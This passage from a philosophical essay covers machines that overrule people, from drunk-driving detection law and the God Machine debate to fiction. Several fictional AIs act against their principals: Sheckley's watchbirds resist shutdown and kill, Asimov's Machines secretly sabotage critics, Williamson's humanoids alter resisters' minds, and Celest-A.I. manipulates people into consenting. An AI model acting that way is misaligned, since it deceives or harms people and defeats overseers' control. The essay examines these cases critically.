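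The Blaze Media article adds that the law does not guarantee an appeal, human review or a time by which a blocked car must start again. The front-door case raised the same problem of release. A future standard could include these protections, but Congress did not require them. According to The Independent, the carmakers' trade association told regulators that one false alarm in every 10,000 trips could affect thousands of unimpaired drivers a day. Based on NHTSA's count of trips, the number would be about 62,000.

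In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected Massie's proposal to cut off funding for the rule by 268 votes to 164. Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails in U.S. House* reports that the majority included 57 Republicans. The law survives but has had no practical effect on new cars. NHTSA's February report gave no date for a standard, and according to Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), the agency had still not formally proposed one by late October. The law allows an extension of up to three years, until November 2027, and carmakers would have at least two years to comply after a final rule.

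Naomi Dunn, a researcher at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, told WSLS's *Federal law could require impaired driver detection technology in new vehicles* (2026) that the technology could save thousands of lives a year, but only if it was accurate and reliable. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost five relatives to a drunk driver in 2019, told the Associated Press that when manufacturers ask for more time, she hears that more people need to die first. She is right that people die during the delay, but a system that often stopped sober drivers might turn the public against the law and delay an effective system even longer.

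### What the pilot, the owner and the car buyer agreed to

The people these machines can overrule have given very different degrees of consent.

| Person | What she knows about the machine | What choice she has |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilot with Auto GCAS | She has trained with it | She can override it, but the Air Force chooses the equipment |
| 737 MAX pilot before the first crash | Nothing about MCAS | She cannot agree to a system she has never heard of |
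| Owner of an aircraft with Autoland | She can learn how it works before buying | She can buy another aircraft, or cancel Autoland in flight |
| Buyer of a new car under section 24220 | It depends on the maker and the future standard | She can buy an older car |

An aircraft owner's consent is strongest when she flies the aircraft herself. She bought the system for an emergency she can imagine, and she can cancel it if it activates when she doesn't need it. Her consent doesn't cover a pilot she hires or a friend who flies with her, though a passenger whose pilot has collapsed would be unlikely to object.

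The fighter pilot's consent is less free, because refusing the system might mean giving up the job. But she knows what it does, and it acts for a few seconds to prevent something she almost certainly doesn't want. The 737 MAX pilots had similar professional training, but it couldn't make their consent informed because it didn't cover MCAS.

Buying a car is poor evidence of consent to a system that the law requires in every new car. A safety award leaves buyers more choice. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans, by 2030, to consider features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, when giving its top safety award. Buyers could then choose a car partly because it had such a system, although a husband or teenager who borrowed the car would not have made that choice.

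A drunk driver's consent matters less because stopping her is defence of others. This reason does not apply to a sober driver whom the car stops by mistake, since she has neither agreed to be stopped nor threatened anyone. The best available justification for such mistakes is that everyone bears a small risk of inconvenience to save thousands of lives, and it holds only if the inconvenience is small.

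If a passive system blocked the car, a sober driver could release it by passing a breath test. A test that cleared 99 per cent of sober drivers would reduce 227 million false interventions a year to about 2.3 million lasting ones. The law requires passive detection, but it doesn't obviously forbid an active test for release. A breath test wouldn't give a woman whom a robot flags as possibly delirious the same quick way to prove the machine wrong.

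## The God Machine argument and the question of authority

The fifth premise requires that someone be able to stop the machine and that the machine or its operator have the authority to act. Philosophers have debated a similar question about authority using an imaginary machine far more powerful than the robot at the front door. That machine could make the woman no longer want to go out, whereas the robot can only keep her indoors against her will.

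### A machine that monitors every mind

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, set their story in 2050. Engineers have altered people's brain cells so that a computer, the God Machine, can read and control them from a distance. It monitors everyone's thoughts, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grossly immoral acts, such as murder, torture or rape. A man about to commit murder changes his mind, feels revulsion at the idea of killing an innocent person, and credits his moral education for the change.

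The God Machine ignores small lies. People in the story disagree about whether it should prevent adultery or cheating in exams. In the Greek translation by Vagena (2018), *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, the machine itself decides this question by preventing only acts that would have led to prison, and the prisons close. It rarely has to intervene, because drugs and other treatments have made people more altruistic and fair.

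The two philosophers want to find out whether anything could justify the hostility most people feel towards the machine. They do not expect anyone to build it.

### The Frankfurt case and the argument

The story relies on a type of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In Persson and Savulescu's version, from *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), a woman has a "freaky mechanism" in her brain that would force her to make the right decision if she were about to make a wrong one. She makes the right decision by herself, for the same reasons anyone else might, and the mechanism never operates. She could not have decided otherwise, but she seems to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism.

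The God Machine extends this device to everyone. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. People who decide by themselves not to commit a terrible act decide freely, even if the machine would have prevented any other decision.
2. The machine interferes only with people who would otherwise commit such acts, and takes away only their ability to commit them.
3. This interference is bad in itself, but much less bad than murder, torture or rape is for the victim.
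4. Society may restrict people's freedom to prevent grave harm to others, as it already does with laws and prisons.
5. Therefore, society may use the machine, even on adults who refuse it.

Savulescu and Persson cite Mill in support of the fourth premise, and think it better for a would-be murderer to change his mind than to kill someone and spend his life in prison. Others disagree about how much freedom is worth. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate about improving people's morals by biological means, David DeGrazia warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, while Bronstein doubts that moral perfection is worth a large-scale loss of autonomy.

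The argument has no premise about who may operate the machine. Even if all four premises are true, they show at most that someone would be justified in using it.

### The locked room, the passport and the pills

The British philosopher John Harris has been the machine's most persistent critic. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, had already argued that education and parental supervision improve people more reliably than drugs or surgery aimed at their morals. He also argued that autonomy requires people to be "free to fall", as God makes them in Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

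Harris compares life under the machine to being in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu reply that a man who wants to stay in such a room stays freely, because he would have made the same decision if the door had been unlocked. If he doesn't know whether it is locked and doesn't check because he wants to stay anyway, he freely chooses not to check. They find it odd to suppose that whether he stays freely depends on what he would have found. Harris's answer, *Moral Blindness* (2016), returns to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who invented the example and thought that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave.

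Both sides can be right, because the man's reasons for staying can earn him credit even if the door is locked and he isn't free to leave. The Frankfurt case supports the first premise as a claim about credit, but it doesn't show that people the machine never overrides have lost nothing.

Harris gives three examples of such losses. Officials cancel a woman's passport without telling her, and she never tries to travel. Seriously ill people save painkillers so that they can end their lives if they need to, but the God Machine replaces the pills with sugar, and the patients die without trying to use them. The machine erases Harris's knowledge of Italian in his sleep, and he never has occasion to speak it again. He thinks all these people are harmed, although none of them finds out.

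He is probably right, but these are all valuable abilities. It is harder to say what a peaceful woman loses if she can no longer commit murder. She would lose something if the machine mistook self-defence for murder, since she might need to fight off a violent partner.

The pills are also outside the machine's stated purpose, because a dying patient who takes them isn't murdering, torturing or raping anyone. Harris replies, in effect, that such a moralistic machine would replace them anyway. So the example works better as a warning that the machine's powers might expand, as the Sharkeys feared with robots that prevent accidents.

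### Freedom to choose and freedom to act

Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, separates two freedoms that Harris tends to treat as one. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors treat a violent man, Alex, so that he feels sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention. On Pugh's reading, Alex can still choose violence but can't carry it out, so he has lost freedom of action. If the treatment had changed his desires so that he never chose violence, he would have lost freedom of choice. The robot that holds the front door shut takes away the woman's freedom of action, but she can still complain, try the window and want to leave, whereas the God Machine would remove her wish to leave.

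Pugh suggests that Harris values the two freedoms together for reasons like Aristotle's, that a good life consists in acting well and that acting well requires a person's choices to make a difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the possible victim survives whatever anyone decides, so nobody can take credit for sparing him. If this is right, the machine deprives everyone of something, including people who would never hurt anybody.

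Pugh has doubts about this defence. A woman may be responsible for a good act as long as she, and not the machine, brought it about, even if the result would have been the same either way. Serious crimes also destroy the health, wealth and friendships that other people need to live well, so a machine that prevented them might do more to help people live good lives than to hinder them.

He then poses a dilemma for anyone who objects to moral enhancement on grounds of freedom. After studies suggested that a certain shade of pink made people less aggressive, an American naval prison painted its holding cells that colour. Like the God Machine, the paint was meant to change behaviour without giving the inmates any reason to behave better. If every such influence destroyed a freedom that no benefit could outweigh, pink paint would be intolerable. But if the freedom matters less than that, preventing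 murder could easily outweigh it.

One possible answer, which Pugh mentions but does not assess, is that people have more control over influences they can perceive. An inmate can see that his cell is pink and ask why. The woman at the front door also knows that something is holding it shut. Nobody could notice the God Machine intervening, so people would have less control over its influence even if it never made a mistake.

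### Whether a machine could block a single intention

It isn't clear that a machine could change one intention without changing the rest of a person's mind. Suppose a man decides to kill his brother for an inheritance, and the machine deletes the decision. He still wants the money, still believes that his brother's death would bring it to him, and has no new objection to killing. He may well make the same decision a minute later. The machine would have to delete it again, much as MCAS kept pushing the aircraft's nose down.

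To change his mind for good, the machine would have to give him a horror of killing, reduce his greed or, as Persson and Savulescu suggest, make him forget the whole thing. Each would change more of him than a single decision. A defender could reply that people sometimes abandon a plan for no reason they can name, and that repeated interruptions would still save the brother. That reply is reasonable, but the second premise then understates how much the machine would interfere.

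People's knowledge of the machine creates another difficulty. Many philosophers think that nobody can intend what he believes to be impossible, and Pugh cites Aristotle's similar claim that people rationally choose only what is in their power. In the story, people know that the machine exists, though not how often it acts. A man who was certain that it worked could wish his brother dead but could hardly plan to kill him. He would be like a man who knows that his door is locked, so the reply to Harris, which depends on the man in the room not knowing this, wouldn't fully apply.

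### Power that the machine never uses

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, argues that the machine would make everyone unfree, including people whose minds it never changed. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who imagines a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave lives as he pleases but is not free, because the master could interfere at any time. The God Machine would have similar power, since the technique it uses to control a desire to kill could control any other desire.

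Persson and Savulescu reject Harris's comparison of the machine to slavery, and say that the machine restricts people only a little, as a decent country's laws do. They admit that it goes further than the law, because people can break laws but the machine would make murder impossible. Their reply is about what the machine does at present, whereas Sparrow objects to what it could do.

Sparrow's objection needs a limit, because otherwise it would apply to any state with an army, which could also enslave its citizens. Pettit answers that power doesn't dominate people if they adequately control how others use it. Whether the God Machine would dominate people therefore depends partly on who could correct it.

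### An assembly that cannot change its mind

Harris asked how anyone could regulate, challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu reply that a democratically elected assembly could review it regularly and decide borderline cases. For example, if people began to commit a permitted act much more often, the case for preventing it would become stronger. But killing and torturing innocent people who have not consented would stay on a permanent list of prevented acts, and some other acts would be on a permanent list of allowed ones. If the assembly's members were about to decide to change either list, the machine would stop them.

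They defend this limit by arguing that democracies make mistakes, and give Germany's election of Hitler in 1933 as an example. Germany's president actually appointed him chancellor, but its parliament then let him make laws without its consent, so their worry is reasonable. Many constitutions also protect some rights from any majority. Germany's present constitution, for instance, forbids amendments that affect its guarantee of human dignity. But a member of the German parliament can still argue for such an amendment and vote for it, and judges who strike it down must give their reasons in public. A member of the God Machine's assembly would find that she no longer wanted to propose the change.

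A permanent list also needs someone to interpret it. S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state described earlier, is innocent and has not consented to anything. Some people regard withdrawing her feeding tube as killing her, and others as letting her die. If the machine took the first view, it could stop her doctors from withdrawing the tube and treat any attempt by the assembly to correct this interpretation as a forbidden change to the list.

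Mistakes about individuals would be even harder to correct. Suppose the machine prevents half a million murders a year, and each of the world's eight billion people has one thought a day that resembles a murderous decision. If it wrongly intervened in only one in a million of those thoughts, it would change about 2.9 million innocent minds a year, nearly six for each murder it prevented. Unlike a sober driver whose car won't start, these people would not know that something had gone wrong, so they could not complain.

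Harris adds that a machine able to make such judgements would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow its inventors' rules. He suggests it might decide that sight leads people into temptation and arrange for all children to be born blind. Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine might malfunction, but point out that billions of people are comfortable believing in a God who knows their every thought and permits the torture of children. They think the machine might be more reliable than such a God. This comparison does little to justify building the machine, because people would have to choose to create it, and believers made no such choice about God.

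### Connecting oneself to the machine

Savulescu and Persson allow that forcing someone to obey the machine's limits may infringe her autonomy, but they think it need not if she connects herself voluntarily, because she then binds herself in advance, as Ulysses did. Someone with a history of violent rages might sensibly want this. Sparrow agrees that people may use biological means to control themselves. He writes that, at worst, an earlier self tyrannises over a later one, and that people have a right to do this within limits.

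Consent of this kind changes the verdict for someone who understands what the machine can do and can disconnect from it. But the machine would have to not alter her wish to disconnect, even though someone who wanted to kill would have a good reason to disconnect first. A cooling-off period might deal with most such cases. If the machine could make her content to stay, her contentment would be no better evidence of consent than the contentment of a patient whose brain implant had changed her mood.

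A voluntary machine also could not abolish serious crime, because criminals would be unlikely to volunteer. The 2012 paper accepts that some adults would have to be connected against their will, though it predicts there would be few if other treatments worked well. Consent can't justify connecting these adults, so the case for compulsion depends entirely on defence of others. It covers far more people than ordinary defence does, since the machine would monitor everyone before anyone had made a threat.

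The paper also defends connecting children, who could choose as adults whether to stay connected. Adults would restrain a child who was about to kill someone, and moral education already tries to shape children's desires. But Sparrow sees an important difference between education and the machine. A teacher owes her pupil reasons he could accept, and he may answer back and even persuade her that she is wrong. The God Machine changes his desires without giving him a reason.

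### Raz's account of authority

The machine's superior judgement might give it a general right to rule even if neither consent nor the prevention of harm can. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) seems to allow this. On his view, legitimate authorities serve the people they direct, and should base their instructions on reasons that already apply to those people. They normally have authority over someone if she is likely to comply better with those reasons by following their instructions than by relying on her own judgement.

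Raz adds that an authority's instruction replaces a person's own assessment of the reasons, instead of being one more reason for her to weigh. Suppose a woman repeatedly has to decide whether two medicines are safe to take together. She is right 70 per cent of the time, and a program is right 95 per cent of the time. If she follows the program only when it agrees with her, she always acts on her own judgement and is still right only 70 per cent of the time. She benefits from its greater accuracy only if she also follows it when she disagrees.

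A more accurate machine could therefore have authority, but only over particular people on particular questions. Raz thought, for example, that an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. The robot at the front door has better information than the woman about her temperature and perhaps about the trains. That doesn't necessarily make it more accurate about whether she should go out, because the reasons that apply to her include her friendship with the woman she is going to meet.

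In "The Problem of Authority" (2006), Raz added a second condition, that acting on the right reasons must matter more than deciding for oneself. A program might predict happy marriages better than any person, but that would not entitle it to choose a woman's husband. The condition also protects the lucid woman's decision to visit her friend, even if the robot is right that she would be better off in bed. It protects the deluded woman much less, because she can't weigh the facts and so can barely make this decision for herself.

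Raz also thought that people must be able to find out whether someone has authority over them. A woman who cannot check how often her robot is right has little reason to treat its orders as binding, however accurate it is.

The condition about deciding for oneself would not protect a would-be murderer, because being able to decide for oneself whether to murder someone has no value. If the God Machine told people not to murder, it might therefore meet Raz's conditions. But the machine changes people's minds instead of telling them what to do, and people obey an authority only if they understand an instruction and act on it.

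Raz wrote that someone who knocks out and locks up people who have a dangerous disease, to protect the public, may be justified but isn't exercising authority over them. Likewise, a robot claims authority over the woman if it orders her to stay indoors, but uses force if it holds the door shut. Even if she ought to obey the order, making her comply needs a further justification, which the robot's accuracy does not provide.

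### Being right and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund made a related point about political experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008), arguing that knowing better than everyone else what should be done does not put someone in charge. Sparrow thinks confusing such knowledge with authority would be dangerous in the case of moral enhancement. If scientists claimed to have measured which citizens were more moral, those citizens might demand extra votes, and dictators would soon claim to be among them. He also asks why people should be trusted with the power to alter one another's minds if, as the advocates believe, they are too immoral to handle existing technology.

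Recent work on artificial intelligence raises the same difficulty about more ordinary programs. In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), John Danaher argued that governments that rely on algorithms for their accuracy may leave citizens less able to understand public decisions or take part in them. Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari (2022) argued that officials' decisions are democratically legitimate only if they rest on reasons that the public can examine. Decisions that depend on the opaque statistics of machine learning fail this test, even if accurate. Seth Lazar (2024) similarly argued that good results don't suffice to justify power. The right people must exercise it by proper procedures, and competent members of the community must be able to check that they do.

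Human judges can be opaque too, and their published reasons may not be their real ones. But people can appeal against a judge's decision, and the state can remove a corrupt judge. Nobody can usefully punish a program or vote it out, so a person or organisation has to answer for what the program does. That is possible if the law identifies an operator, gives people a way to challenge decisions and requires records that show what happened.

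These arguments are mainly about public power. A woman who buys a robot to remind her about her pills can follow its advice without any authorization from parliament. But when a company's robot holds her door shut, the company is using a power that the law normally withholds from private businesses. The American law on impaired driving meets part of the democratic objection, because elected representatives passed it and can repeal it. However, they did not guarantee an appeal to a driver who is wrongly blocked. The nearest English equivalent for the care company is the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which is hard to apply to a robot.

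## What fiction has made of the question

Nobody has lived under a machine with a general power to overrule people for their own good, but science fiction writers have described such machines since the 1940s. Their stories are useful for testing the five premises because an author can follow a rule much further than an engineer safely could.

### Guarding people from harm

In July 1947, *Astounding Science Fiction* published Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands". Small black robots called humanoids, all controlled by one brain on a distant planet, arrive in the town of Two Rivers. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They soon forbid anything that might endanger anyone, including driving.

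At first the humanoids supervise everyone because anyone can come to harm. They don't diagnose people or ask whether a person can judge a risk for himself. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, finds that they consider his wishes only when no danger is involved. The directive requires them to obey people as well as guard them, but they always put guarding first.

A humanoid asks Underhill to sign a document that would transfer all his property to the Humanoid Institute in return for its service. When he says he would rather run his own business, it tells him he has no choice. It also expects a free trial to make most households glad to sign. His bank, which has received a large deposit from the Institute, refuses to lend him any more money. No one uses force against him, but a signature under these conditions would be very poor evidence of consent.

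Later, the humanoids treat unhappiness itself as a malfunction. They operate on the brains of people who resist them, so that those people can live contentedly under the directive. One patient is Sledge, the old man who invented the humanoids and has been trying to stop them. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, a summary of the story, the humanoids say afterwards that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. Sledge no longer remembers his former life and says he is happy. On the way home, Underhill hurriedly assures a humanoid that he is perfectly happy too and needs no operation.

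His lie shows that once people know unhappiness leads to surgery, the humanoids can learn almost nothing from people's claims to be happy. By using this treatment, the humanoids have left themselves no way to measure their success except by looking inside people's heads.

They also have a rule against violence. A humanoid tells Underhill that it can't injure a human being unless this prevents a greater injury to someone else. Such a rule does little good if the machine decides what counts as injury, and the humanoids could justify operating on Sledge in two ways. They could classify the operation as treatment rather than injury, or they could say that his plan would have left whole planets unprotected.

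The story mainly attacks the fourth premise, because the directive makes no allowance for proportion. Schlock Value's review *With Folded Hands* (2021) finds the story's genius in making the robots extremely helpful instead of evil. Williamson traced the feeling behind the story to his childhood. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991), he told the critic Larry McCaffery that his parents had kept him in a crib too long to protect him from the dangers of a remote Mexican ranch. He had felt "over protected by people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". He recognised the connection only when he looked back at the story much later.

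Critics disagree more about the novel that followed, *The Humanoids* (1949). At the end, the humanoids alter the mind of their chief opponent, who then sees no reason to resist them. Kirkus Reviews contrasts the short story's "chilling dystopian conclusion" with the novel's more hopeful one. Williamson said he had meant the ending to be tragic, as told by people the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He saw reviews in about 50 newspapers, and no two reviewers interpreted it the same way. The ending is hard to interpret because a man might describe himself in the same words whether the humanoids had cured him of a foolish hatred or damaged his mind.

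### A definition of murder

The Prime Directive is plainly too broad, but the American government in Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953) starts with an aim that almost nobody would oppose, preventing murder. Thousands of flying machines patrol the country. They detect the brain waves and glandular changes that precede most murders, then knock the attacker down with an electric shock. In its first rescue, a watchbird stops a panicking thief from shooting a grocer.

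A watchbird detects an intention to attack rather than an illness. The justification for stopping the attacker is the defence of others, so the attacker's consent is irrelevant. Watchbirds resemble the God Machine in this respect, but they act on people's bodies rather than their minds.

Some murderers show none of the usual signs. Engineers estimate that watchbirds relying on those signs would stop only 70 per cent of murders, so they add circuits that let the birds learn new signs and share them. No person checks what the birds learn. Violent crime at first falls to about a quarter of its former level, but then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker.

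The engineers defined murder as an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another. The birds apply this definition to a growing list of people.

| Whom the birds stop | The supposed victim | Does the original definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A slaughterhouse worker | An animal | Yes |
| An executioner | The condemned man | Yes |
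| A surgeon making an incision | The patient, who dies without the operation | Yes, if read literally |
| An engineer switching off a watchbird | The watchbird | Only if a machine is a living organism |
| A driver turning off his engine | The car | Only if a machine is a living organism |

The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* (2026) attributes the catastrophe to learning combined with absolute literal-mindedness. This explains the last two rows well, since the birds had to extend the idea of an organism to include themselves, but literal-mindedness alone is enough to explain the first three. The engineers had written "living organism" where they meant "person", and nobody noticed because everyone in the factory made the same assumption. SFFaudio, a website about audio fiction, takes "Watchbird" as an example of how people use words such as "murder" and "kill" to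 map the world, which fits the first three rows better.

Not all the extensions are clearly mistakes. When the manufacturer Gelsen hears about the slaughterhouse, he says he never liked that business anyway, and opponents of the death penalty might be glad to see a watchbird in the execution chamber. Even if those opponents are right, no voter or judge decided to end executions, so the birds lack the authority that the fifth premise requires.

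Sheckley also describes a subtler error. The watchbirds are allowed to kill if all other means fail. By their count, murder has increased enormously since they began work, because they now include the swatting of flies. They infer that stunning people has failed and start to kill them. A real monitoring program could make a milder version of this mistake. If it gradually counted more kinds of behaviour as agitation, its records would show agitation rising, and gentle measures would seem not to be working. An operator could guard against this by keeping the old definition for comparison and having someone else do the counting.

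By this time nobody can switch the watchbirds off. They have concluded that they are alive, so they refuse to return to the factory, where engineers would "murder" them. The manufacturers build faster machines, called Hawks, to hunt them down. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers other living things it could kill.

Gelsen concludes that people should use machines, but not as "judges and teachers and fathers". The plot supports a narrower lesson. The disaster depends on a careless definition, unsupervised learning and the lack of a remote off switch, and a watchbird limited to people who point guns at others might have kept saving lives. Gelsen replies that to write the right exceptions, the engineers would have to know exactly what murder is, and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need watchbirds. His first claim is a serious point about how hard such rules are to write, but his second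 is wrong because defining murder perfectly would not stop people from committing it.

### The wrong standard of health

Sheckley's "Bad Medicine" (1956) concerns a machine whose definitions are precise but made for another species. Elwood Caswell wants to kill his best friend, Magnessen, and knows at least part of the time that this is a symptom. He buys a therapy machine to use at home, but the clerk mistakenly sells him a model made for Martians, who have never had any tendency to homicide.

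The machine rejects the word "homicidal" as meaningless. It diagnoses "feem desire", a Martian condition, and asks about the tree that nursed Caswell in infancy. When he says no tree nursed him, it records blockage, resentment and repression. It dismisses his memories of his parents as fantasies.

The story challenges the first premise, and it would be a bigger problem for Boorse's account than for Wakefield's. Boorse's account compares a person with others of the same kind, so the result depends on choosing the right group. Compared with healthy Martians, Caswell lacks something normal. The machine is right that he is ill, but it diagnoses the wrong illness because it compares him with the wrong population. A home monitor that learned what is normal from healthy young adults might make a similar mistake about a 79-year-old's sleep.

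The machine also can't discover its error. It reasons that because its theory works, every symptom must fit it. When Caswell guesses at random that the Martian word for the tree might mean a forest fire, a salt tablet or a revolver, the machine finds a pattern in his guesses. No answer he could give would count against the diagnosis, so the second premise also fails, however sensitive the machine's instruments are.

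Caswell's consent looks better than anyone else's in these stories. He seeks treatment and pays for it, and according to the instructions he is the boss and can end a session at any time. After four hours he does, calling the machine a fake. He picks up his gun and sets off to kill Magnessen. At the door he suddenly seems to remember the tree, and he goes back to the machine by himself.

This consent has two flaws. Nobody told him that the machine was for Martians, so he never agreed to the treatment he received. His right to stop protected him only while he wanted to stop, and the treatment changed whether he did. An "opt out" button protects people much less against a machine that influences their beliefs than against one that holds a door shut, because the woman at the door still wants to leave.

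A company investigator called Rath eventually traces Caswell, who seems calm, says he no longer wants to kill anyone and hands over his revolver. The therapy has worked by every test available to Rath, and a trial that counted only murders would also record Caswell as cured. Once alone, however, Caswell plans to torment Magnessen in a Martian manner, for the rest of a long life, because Magnessen cut down the tree.

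Sheckley doesn't present human diagnosis as a safe alternative. The clerk, who has worked in the shop for a week, believes that redheads are prone to schizophrenia, and he later "remembers" that Caswell was once an alcoholic. Magnessen, who knows Caswell best, is no help either, because he refuses to believe that his oldest friend would hurt him.

### A gun that reads the mind

The Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, which began in 2012, links a weapon to a diagnosis of mental health. A network called the Sibyl System scans the population and gives each person a "crime coefficient", a measure of how likely they are to commit a crime. Police officers carry a gun called a Dominator, whose trigger locks if the target's coefficient is below 100. The gun paralyses targets from 100 to 299 and kills those at 300 or above. The authorities also confine many people who have high coefficients but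 have committed no crime, without asking for their consent.

In the first episode, a man kidnaps and assaults a woman. An officer kills him in front of her, and her own coefficient rises so high that the gun would kill her too. Akane Tsunemori, a new inspector, paralyses her colleague before he can fire. She then talks to the terrified woman until the reading falls and the weapon returns to its paralysing mode.

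The number may accurately measure the woman's state of mind at that moment, but it is a terrible reason to kill her, because her state is temporary and the police helped cause it. The more she fears the gun, the more its reading supports shooting her. A care robot would make the same mistake if it gripped a frightened woman's arms and then took her racing pulse as proof of delirium.

The opposite error comes later in the season. Shogo Makishima murders a friend of Tsunemori's in front of her while she aims a Dominator at him, but his coefficient stays low, so the trigger remains locked. In another episode, a man beats a woman to death in a busy street while people watch. His helmet copies other people's healthy readings, so the scanners raise no alarm. The onlookers can hardly believe what they see, and they have relied on the system for so long that they no longer act on their own judgement.

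Officers have only partial control over a Dominator, although its need for a human finger on the trigger might seem to satisfy the fifth premise. Tsunemori can refuse to fire, and the kidnapped woman lives because somebody does refuse, but Tsunemori can't fire when the weapon blocks the shot. For most devices, it would be sensible to let people prevent the use of force but not compel it, since a wrongful killing is irreversible. Here it leaves the police helpless because they depend on one weapon.

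The series shows the Sibyl System's benefits as well as its harms. Most citizens live in safety and many are content. Tsunemori learns that the system consists of the linked brains of people whom its own scans could not judge, some of them murderers. She despises it, but at the end of the first season she leaves it running because she fears that society would collapse without it. Her choice illustrates how removing a machine can become very harmful even after people have lost every reason to trust it.

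### A machine that must obtain consent

The stories so far suggest an obvious safeguard, which is to forbid the machine to act without permission. "Friendship is Optimal" (2012), a story published online by the author Iceman, is about a machine with that restriction. In the summary on TV Tropes, a website about storytelling conventions, a games company builds an artificial intelligence to run an online world based on *My Little Pony*, a children's cartoon. The program, Celest-A.I., has one drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", and everything it does to them must be completely consensual.

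Celest-A.I. learns what a person values and offers to move her mind permanently out of her human body and into the game, where it can satisfy those values far better than the outside world does. It acts only after she has said yes, so it never has to override her in the sense used here, and it doesn't need to find that anyone is malfunctioning.

But it is very good at getting people to say yes. It understands human psychology, thinks much faster than any person, and gains enough influence over the world to arrange events so that almost anyone will agree, as TV Tropes notes of a reluctant character called Lars. As more people leave, civilisation decays around those who remain. Every departure is voluntary in the narrow sense that nobody drags the person in, but staying becomes less attractive each year because of an arrangement that those who hold out never accepted.

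The rule also treats the two answers unequally, because a refusal lasts only until the machine asks again, while an acceptance is permanent. If the machine asks someone every day, and she has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing each day, independently of the other days, the chance that she agrees within a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97 per cent. A programmer could partly correct this by making a refusal binding for several years, or by requiring the same answer on several widely separated days. Neither change would help much if the machine could spend those years making her life outside the game unbearable.

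The story therefore challenges the third premise's reliance on earlier consent. Consent protects people partly because the person who asks for it can't easily control whether they give it. If a machine can produce agreement at will, the agreement shows only that the machine sought it. The care company's form raises a milder version of the same problem if the company's own robot explained the form, chose a moment when the woman was tired, and mentioned care homes.

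*MLP*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, reports that readers split fairly evenly between seeing what happens to the people in the game as a utopia and seeing it as a horrifying dystopia. A typical reaction was that it would be hell but still better than today's world. TV Tropes is firmer, saying that some fans had to have it explained that the story was cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment.

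The fans may have understood the story. Iceman lets the machine succeed, so the people in the game do get friendship and much of what they value. A reader who judges an intervention by how well people's lives go has reason to approve, while one who thinks a person must be able to refuse will object even if every inhabitant is delighted. Reading the story more carefully would not settle this, because the disagreement is about morality rather than the plot.

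### Machines that do better

Isaac Asimov viewed powerful machines more favourably. The first of his Three Laws of Robotics, introduced in 1942, forbids a robot to hurt anyone or to stand by while someone gets hurt. The second requires robots to obey orders unless this would conflict with the first. Taken literally, these laws would make the robot hold the front door shut against the lucid woman as well as the deluded one, much as Williamson's humanoids would.

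In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Asimov applies the first law to all of humanity. Four great computers, called the Machines, run the economy of the world in 2052. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries about small errors in production, because the Machines shouldn't make any. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains that the errors are deliberate. The Machines have identified a political movement that opposes them and judged that humanity would suffer if it succeeded. The errors remove some of its members from their positions and do as little other damage as possible.

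This is the best case in these stories for the fourth premise. The Machines don't touch anyone's body, they use the mildest means that will work, and they prevent wars and depressions. Calvin answers the complaint that people have lost control of their future by saying that they never had it, because economic forces, wars and other things they did not understand had always governed their lives.

Calvin's answer overlooks that a depression may ruin a critic of the government, but not because of his criticism, whereas the Machines select people for being their critics. They tell no one, because the knowledge would make people unhappy, so nobody can appeal. Byerley also can't test Calvin's explanation, which is right only because Asimov wrote the story that way. A broken computer would have produced errors in the steel figures too, and Calvin could easily have found a benevolent purpose behind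 them.

Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a rich interstellar society run largely by intelligent machines, depict a more attractive kind of override. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a citizen explains that a machine called a slap-drone follows a murderer everywhere to make sure he never kills again. He may otherwise live as he likes, though he can expect few social invitations.

The slap-drone doesn't require a theory of mental health, because it responds to something the person has already done and uses force only if he tries to do it again. He hasn't consented, but other people's safety makes his consent unnecessary. He can see the drone and argue with it, and he remains free to hate it. The Culture's machines could read and alter minds, a power close to the God Machine's, but for the most part they choose not to. In *Excession* (1996), they regard reading a person's thoughts without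 permission as disgraceful, and they shun a ship that does so.

In *Surface Detail* (2010), even this rule expands to cover someone who has killed nobody. A slap-drone accompanies Lededje Y'breq, who wants revenge on the man who murdered her before the Culture's technology brought her back to life. The drone is acting on a prediction, as the watchbirds do. The prediction is a good one, since she does intend to kill him, but acting on it removes the safeguard of waiting for a proven act.

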